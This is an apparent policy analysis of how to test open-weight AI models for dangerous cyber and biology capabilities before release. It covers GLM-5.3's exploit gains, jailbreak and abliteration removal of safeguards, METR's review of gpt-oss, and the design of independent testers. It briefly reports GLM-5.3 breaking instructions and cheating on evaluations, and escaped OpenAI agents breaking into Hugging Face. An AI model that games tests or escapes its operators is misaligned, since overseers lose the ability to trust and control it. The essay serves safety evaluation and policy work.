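Odds are a fairer measure than percentage points here because a model that already scores 77 per cent has little room to rise. They also fit the statistical model that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses to compare AI models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

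p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds rose more than twice as much for building attacks as for finding flaws. If GLM-5.3 had simply become better at everything, the last column would show roughly equal figures, because a rise in θ multiplies the odds of solving every task by the same number. The figures would not match exactly, since each test mixes easy and hard tasks and ExploitBench gives partial credit.

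The scores rose most on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which isn't a hacking test. This suggests that much of the new attacking skill came from general improvement at long computer tasks with many steps. Wallace and colleagues had attributed most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to weakness at this kind of work, but they tried to improve the model mainly with 264 hacking puzzles. Z.ai instead scaled up training on many kinds of long tasks, and hacking ability rose along with other skills. A test that fine-tunes a model only on hacking exercises could miss such gains.

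A regulator would also have judged the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 differently depending on the benchmark, because the score rose modestly on CyberGym but more than doubled on ExploitBench.

#### A developer surprised by its own model

Z.ai writes in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up training. The company had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at building attacks exceeded what its designers intended.

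Z.ai partly automated the training. It needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. For some tasks, the agents also wrote the reward signals. A separate grading agent first checked that each task could be solved and then scored the model's attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader only if it passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

An attacker with similar agents would need fewer skilled people to prepare the training material, but would still need computers able to train a very large model and someone to design the system.

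#### The two-week delay

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, after what it called two more weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card contains pages of benchmark settings but no results from that evaluation. A reader can't tell whether Z.ai fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, or what result would have delayed the release further.

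The GLM-5.3 licence allows anyone to fine-tune the model and use it commercially. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, so a small group can retrain it privately without one.

#### Checks by outsiders

Z.ai had a commercial reason to report large gains, but outside tests mostly agree with its figures. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and a later joint test by the American and British institutes put it at 24 per cent, close to Z.ai's 24.4. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

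*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in its tests, but broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers in separate evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. Z.ai tried to prevent such shortcuts in its own hacking tests by removing the code's revision history, which might reveal how a flaw was fixed, and by blocking all but a few essential websites.

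#### What kind of evidence this is

GLM-5.2, as released in June, would have scored about 24 per cent on ExploitBench. Two months later, a model built on the same base scored 30 points more. A legal limit of 40 per cent would have allowed GLM-5.2's release, even with 15 points added to its score as a safety margin.

But those 30 points are the gap between an unmodified model and a retrained one, and nobody published an adversarial fine-tuning test of GLM-5.2 to measure that gap beforehand. CAISI noted that Z.ai reported no scores on hacking benchmarks when it released the model. A good test might have revealed 25 of the 30 points or only 5.

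Z.ai was also not a typical outsider, because it had built the base model and had its own training software, staff and computers. Tse and colleagues would put an attacker with such means in their top tier. The model card doesn't give the cost of the extra training, so we can't tell from this case whether someone with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed could have done the same. It is also not quite clear which version of the model Z.ai trained further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2, while the card mentions only the shared base model. If Z.ai started from an earlier version that it had never published, outsiders would have had to start from a different one.

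The case is still useful evidence that more training can greatly improve even a strong model. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and it still had a great deal of room to improve. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss seemed to have been trained so heavily already that more training would add little.

### What CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measured

CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). By then the weights had been public for a month. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers, so the results apply to the public weights without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service.

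For cybersecurity, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests and tried each with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack but don't mention a crime. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

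CAISI tested these safeguards only with prompts. It did not test any version of the model whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which edits the weights to cancel the internal signal that leads to a refusal. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

How much this omission matters depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 already cooperated fully with the exploit tasks, so removing its refusals would probably have added little to its ExploitBench score. Only capability training could have revealed the much higher scores that came in August. In biology, the model refused some questions, and removing its refusals would presumably have let it answer more of them. However, CAISI's biology test measures only whether the model complies and in how much detail, not whether its answers are correct.

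Anthropic ran similar tests on GLM-5.3, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the comparison favours closed models. The exact percentage matters little for a downloaded copy, because users can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

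### How far open models trail closed ones

Regulators can also anticipate what an open-weight model's users will be able to do by looking at the best closed models and estimating how long open ones take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

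The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 separate hacking tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks.

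The open model was also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. An attacker with a fixed computing budget therefore gets more attempts from the open model, which matters a good deal if success takes repeated tries.

Later estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several hacking benchmarks. On that index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The delay looks shorter on building attacks alone. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders.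 With so few successes, a difference of six could easily be chance.

AISI thought Mythos Preview was one of two models that had made an unusually large jump. It warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump. On this one measure, GLM-5.3 repeated it in under five months.

People designing a release rule can use the delay to estimate roughly when a given ability will appear in public weights. The delay can't replace a test of a particular model, because all of these estimates are for models as their developers released them. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also did not retrain them. If outsiders can add anything like what Z.ai added to GLM-5.2, a dangerous ability could become freely available much sooner than the published delay suggests.

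The estimates are also of little help in predicting who will lead next. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A month later, GLM-5.3 had overtaken K3 on ExploitBench.

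### What outsiders did with gpt-oss

OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss is the best-known forecast of what fine-tuning could do to an open-weight model, so the obvious next step would be to check whether anyone has exceeded it.

Outsiders began changing the models almost immediately. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model that he had trained on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. He wanted to undo the later stages of OpenAI's training and recover something like the original text predictor. His version answered requests that the released model refused, although he had not trained it on harmful material. This confirms that refusals are easy to remove, as OpenAI had assumed from the start. It does not test the estimate, because Morris was not trying to make the model better at biology or hacking.

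To check OpenAI's figures properly, a team would take the larger model, spend a known amount on training it for one dangerous skill, and run the tests that Wallace and colleagues used. A score well above theirs would show that OpenAI had missed something. If several capable teams tried and failed to get such a score, there would be some reason to trust the method. Without results like these, nobody can say how close OpenAI's figures were to the highest scores the model could reach.

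Attackers have little reason to fine-tune gpt-oss and so provide evidence of whether OpenAI's forecast was accurate. Since mid-2026 they have been able to download models that are much better than gpt-oss even before any fine-tuning, so a group that wants to misuse an open-weight model would start with one of those. The forecast's accuracy is therefore less important for the risk from gpt-oss itself, but it still matters for a law that would require other developers to make the same kind of forecast.

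Public fine-tuning of the largest models also seems to be rare. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows 410,074 downloads in a month but lists only three fine-tuned versions, along with 37 compressed ones, which people make so that the model will run on smaller machines. The count leaves out versions people keep private, as a criminal group or an intelligence service presumably would. But it suggests that professional teams may strip the safeguards from a model of this size and publish the result less often than they do with small models.

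### From test scores to attacks

A high score on a hacking test shows that a model can do part of what an attacker does, but not that releasing it will lead to more attacks. The early evidence from GLM-5.3's release is inconclusive on whether it does.

Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its weights were released. According to Blanco, he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

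Lambert's observation deserves some weight, but it covers only 39 days. If serious attacks traceable to the model happen at random, with an average of λ over such a period, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ, which falls to 5 per cent when λ reaches 3. Seeing none is therefore good evidence against an average of more than about three traceable attacks. If investigators can link only one attack in ten to a particular model, the average including untraced attacks could still be about 30.

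Linking an attack to a model is hard when the attacker runs the weights privately, because no company has a record of the requests. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Identifying the agent software doesn't necessarily reveal whose weights it was running.

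Defenders use the same models. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the American models it tried had declined to help. A count of attacks would leave out those that such work prevented, and a benchmark score doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will use the ability more.

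The tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that does well on both might still fail against a company with a competent security team, though many organisations don't have one.

### Novices with and without AI

In biology, test results are further removed from actual harm, because someone has to do physical work in a laboratory. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, but the company's tests of gpt-oss had the model answer questions on its own. Two trials published in 2026 included human participants.

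*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 153 novices that ran from June to August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of those without (about five). The trial therefore found no benefit from AI on its main measure.

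The study did not rule out a benefit from AI either. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered novices, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubled their chances.

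*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had taken four of the sets using the internet, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The AI models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them did, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them.

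The trials used different tasks and people, so the contrast between them is only suggestive, but it fits a simple explanation. Written problems resemble the benchmarks on which AI models do well, and a model can supply most of the answer. In a laboratory, a novice also has to handle equipment, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot can help with these tasks only as far as the novice can describe the problem.

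A rule that blocked a release because of a biology benchmark score could therefore block a model that gives novices little practical help. A rule could also make the opposite error and allow a model that gives substantial help. The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at troubleshooting from a photograph or a confused description. The participants were also novices, and someone with laboratory training but no knowledge of viruses might gain more from the same answers.

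The objection is weaker for hacking. An exploit is software, so a model that produces a working one in a test has already made what an attacker would use. A legislature would have better grounds for relying on benchmarks alone in cybersecurity than in biology.

Trials with people are too slow to run before every release. The laboratory trial took a summer, whereas Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Governments could run a trial every year or so and use the results to estimate a novice's chances of success in the laboratory from a model's benchmark score. Developers would then run only the benchmarks, on a fine-tuned copy, and regulators would adjust the limit as new trial results came in. Only nine people across both groups finished the core sequence in the laboratory trial, so future trials would need many more participants, or easier tasks, to support a precise limit.

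## Who would run the test, check it and publish it

So far, developers have run adversarial fine-tuning tests on their own models and reported the scores. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and Thinking Machines tested Inkling, and both companies could have published the weights whatever they found. If the law let developers publish only after a pass, they would have a reason to test less aggressively.

### The incentive to stop early

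A developer can run a weak test without falsifying anything. It can fine-tune the model on a small dataset, test it without a web browser or stop after the first reassuring run, and defend each choice as a sensible way to save resources.

Suppose a model is dangerous with probability d. One more training run would cost c and, if there is a danger, would expose it with probability q. The developer would then lose the release, which is worth B. If it skips the run and publishes a dangerous model, outsiders may expose the danger later, with probability s, and the developer would lose P in fines, lawsuits and customers. The extra run pays for the developer only if

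d · q · (s · P − B) > c

If s · P is smaller than B, the left side is negative, and the developer is better off without the run even if it is free. Say the release is worth $20 million, later exposure would cost $50 million, and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is $5 million, less than the release is worth, so the developer would rather not do the run. If the chance of exposure were 60 per cent, the expected penalty would be $30 million. With d at 10 per cent and q at 30 per cent, any run costing less than $300,000 would be worth doing.

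The formula leaves out conscience, which has some influence on a team of safety researchers, but it helps identify what a law could change. The law could fix the number and kind of runs beforehand, so that the developer has less to choose. It could have a second team repeat the attack, which raises s. It could also lower B by letting a developer that fails the test keep selling access to the model through its own servers. Higher fines alone would do little while the chance of exposure stays near zero.

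Anyone can repeat the attack once the weights are published, so a weak test by the developer should be likely to be exposed. But nobody seems to have repeated OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss with comparable resources. A regulator could pay a second team for every point by which it beats the developer's score, though that team might then be tempted to train the model on the test questions.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss test

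OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method before the release: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR published its account in October 2025, about two months after the weights came out.

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini after the same kind of fine-tuning. METR's reviewers also questioned the researchers for an hour. METR was therefore commenting on a trial run with a different model, and it does not mention having access to gpt-oss.

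OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it proposed more tests or ways to draw out more dangerous capability, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That deadline excluded slow work such as a trial with human novices, however informative. OpenAI also didn't ask METR what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker improved the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result for others to build on.

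METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did with them is as follows.

| Kind of recommendation | Urgent | Urgent and implemented | All | All implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more capability | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Protections | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

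Some of these recommendations changed the attack. METR wanted training data closer to ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added the dataset in which o3 had inserted errors into protocols. METR also asked for checks on ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and reran all the models. Here outside scrutiny made the models look less capable, so it doesn't always make the results more alarming.

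#### Eight or nine

METR says that OpenAI reported incorporating nine of METR's 17 recommendations, one more than METR counts. But the nine in OpenAI's model card appears to be a different figure. OpenAI writes there that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 that they had labelled urgent. Twelve is also one too many if METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent, because the other reviewers' five could bring the urgent total to 11 at most. OpenAI may have merged or split some recommendations, but readers can't check because neither organisation published the full list.

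OpenAI did explain why it turned down three urgent suggestions:

- It had already tried a stronger scaffold on some tests and expected little from using it on all of them.
- It declined to estimate what an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse, because closed models seldom refused its mostly harmless test questions.
- It kept ProtocolQA in the assessment, although a reviewer wanted to drop it for covering real troubleshooting imperfectly.

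The last decision may have helped OpenAI, because ProtocolQA was one of the tests on which gpt-oss fell short of the experts. Whether it did depends on how OpenAI combines its test results into a verdict, which outsiders don't know.

#### The thresholds nobody outside could see

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI listed METR's request for these criteria as implemented, but METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it uses a holistic process to decide. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

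Registering a threshold in advance is meant to stop a developer from changing it after seeing the score. Outsiders can rely on the registration only if one of them holds a copy of the threshold. Ideally, METR would have developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same across releases. Because new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, it would also accept regular updates if the public or outside reviewers see them before any test that uses them.

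METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it did remove one substantive passage at OpenAI's request. In its discussion of the thresholds, the issue on which it was least satisfied, METR had referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

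### Who has the weights, the chips and the experts

A law could keep this arrangement, in which the developer runs the test and outsiders review it, or assign the test to accredited independent testers or a government body.

| | Developer with outside review | Accredited independent tester | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The developer's own | Bought, or donated by developers | Paid for by the public |
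| Expertise | Strongest in training the model; hires subject experts | Strongest in evaluation | Can draw on weapons and security specialists |
| Legal access to the weights | Owns them | By contract only | Mostly by agreement, except where a law such as the EU's AI Act gives powers |
| Likely bias | Wants to publish | Wants the next contract | Political pressure |

#### Outside reviewers

The first arrangement needs the least new money, but reviewers see only what the developer shows them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

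Some terms have improved since METR's 2025 review. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a later assessment with more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier ones. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. In response, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said it signs off reports only from firms that are new to its models.

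Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle with an open-weight model. The developer is about to give the weights to everyone, including its rivals, so the reviewer needs to keep them secret for only a few weeks. But the developer's data and training software stay valuable, and a reviewer may need to see both to judge how good the attack was.

#### Accredited testers

An independent tester would do the fine-tuning itself, so it would need the weights before they are published. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states.

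Goyal and colleagues studied whether more data and computing can make up for less access to a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the model. Queries and computing mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. None of the tasks involved fine-tuning, where more data and computing can hardly make up for less access, because a tester can't freely retrain weights it doesn't have.

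Accreditation for open models would need much new thinking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes third-party audits based on deep access to non-public information, covers only closed-weight models. Testers already know how to handle sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model.

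Deciding who chooses the tester is harder. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, and a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. METR is funded by donations, but it also receives model access and free usage from the companies it assesses. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. An accrediting body could assign testers at random and pay them from a common fund, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

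Companies might also check each other. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the idea in an essay, modelling it on the American financial industry's self-regulator. These companies have ample chips and expertise, but they all sell closed models, and developers of competing open models might not trust them to set the test. OpenAI and Anthropic also nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A rival has the skill to attack a model and no wish to go easy on it, but it may exaggerate what it finds.

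#### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but without a legal right of access they depend on developers' goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI. About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. CAISI, the American counterpart, assessed GLM-5.2 without needing permission, but only because the weights were already public. A release precondition could close this gap by requiring developers to give testers early access.

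Government testers also answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration could press such a body to pass a favoured company's model or fail a foreign one.

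### What it would cost

OpenAI has not published the cost of its test. The seven-figure sum in the paper by Wallace and colleagues is the computing budget of a hypothetical attacker. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about a quarter of the computing that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times less computing to train, so a $1 million attack on it would cost more than twice as much as its training run. A rule that set the same dollar budget for testing every model would therefore be most expensive, relative to training costs, for developers of small models.

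Expert labor adds to the cost. For ProtocolQA alone, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates set the expert baseline. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used about half of the more than 100 protocols that scientists submitted. The nearest published figure for an outside tester comes from METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which says METR could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. That is a fundraising target for a year's work, not the price of a test, but it suggests that a capable independent tester would need millions of dollars a year.

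Developers could share many of these costs. A common facility could keep the chips, the training software, the specialists and a set of secret test questions, so a small developer would bring only its weights. Sharing the secret questions would be especially useful because public ones end up in training data. The facility could also fine-tune the comparison models once for everybody. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune all of them. The facility's staff would also have no stake in whether a model is released.

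Small developers might have to wait their turn, however, and would have to trust the facility with unreleased weights. The facility would also attract thieves, because it would hold models that experts had made as dangerous as they could. It would therefore need strong security and a rule for deleting the modified copies.

Repeating every test in full would roughly double the computing bill. Under a cheaper plan, large developers would run the full attack themselves. The facility would remove the refusals from every model, make a few short training runs with its own settings, and repeat the full attack on a few models chosen at random. Developers would have more reason to test properly if they didn't know whether their model would be chosen.

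### What to publish and what to withhold

Wallace and colleagues decided that the risk of their paper helping attackers did not outweigh the benefits of transparency, because they shared only general methods, such as reinforcement learning with a web browser. They kept the fine-tuned weights private. They don't give a reason, but releasing the weights would have given anyone the result of the attack without the money or expertise that their threat model assumes an attacker has.

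Attackers and checkers mostly need different information. An attacker would gain most from the modified weights, the specialised training data and the exact settings. Someone checking the claim first needs to know how hard the developer tried, what result would have counted as dangerous, and what the developer left out. A public report could cover most of this safely, and OpenAI's publications on gpt-oss already cover part of it.

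| Item in a public report | What OpenAI published for gpt-oss | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker budget | An example of a seven-figure computing budget | The computing and staff time it actually used |
| Domains | Biology and cybersecurity, with a reason for not fine-tuning for AI research | Harms outside its three tracked categories that it did not test |
| Comparison models | o3 and three open-weight models | Results for the open-weight models after fine-tuning |
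| Score ranges | Scores with margins of error | The spread between repeated training runs |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Reference scores for some tests | The threshold for High, with proof of when OpenAI set it |
| Methods not tried | A list of several | A rough estimate of how much each might add |

Some of these items could help attackers. A list of untried methods could give them ideas, so a developer might name "further training on raw text" without saying which text. Attackers can also use precise scores to choose the best model to start from. A range, such as "below the median expert", reveals less but makes small increases from one release to the next harder to see.

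A published threshold could tempt a developer to aim just below it. Keeping the questions secret would make that harder without hiding the threshold.

The developer could give the reviewer or regulator the training data, settings and full results in confidence, and mark any omissions in the public version. There will be disputes over these omissions, because what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. If the developer makes the final decision on redactions, it can remove the evidence that its test was weak.

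The reviewer's statement also has to come out early enough to affect the release. METR's came out too late to do so for gpt-oss. A law could require the developer to publish the review, including any recommendations the developer rejected, before publishing the weights.
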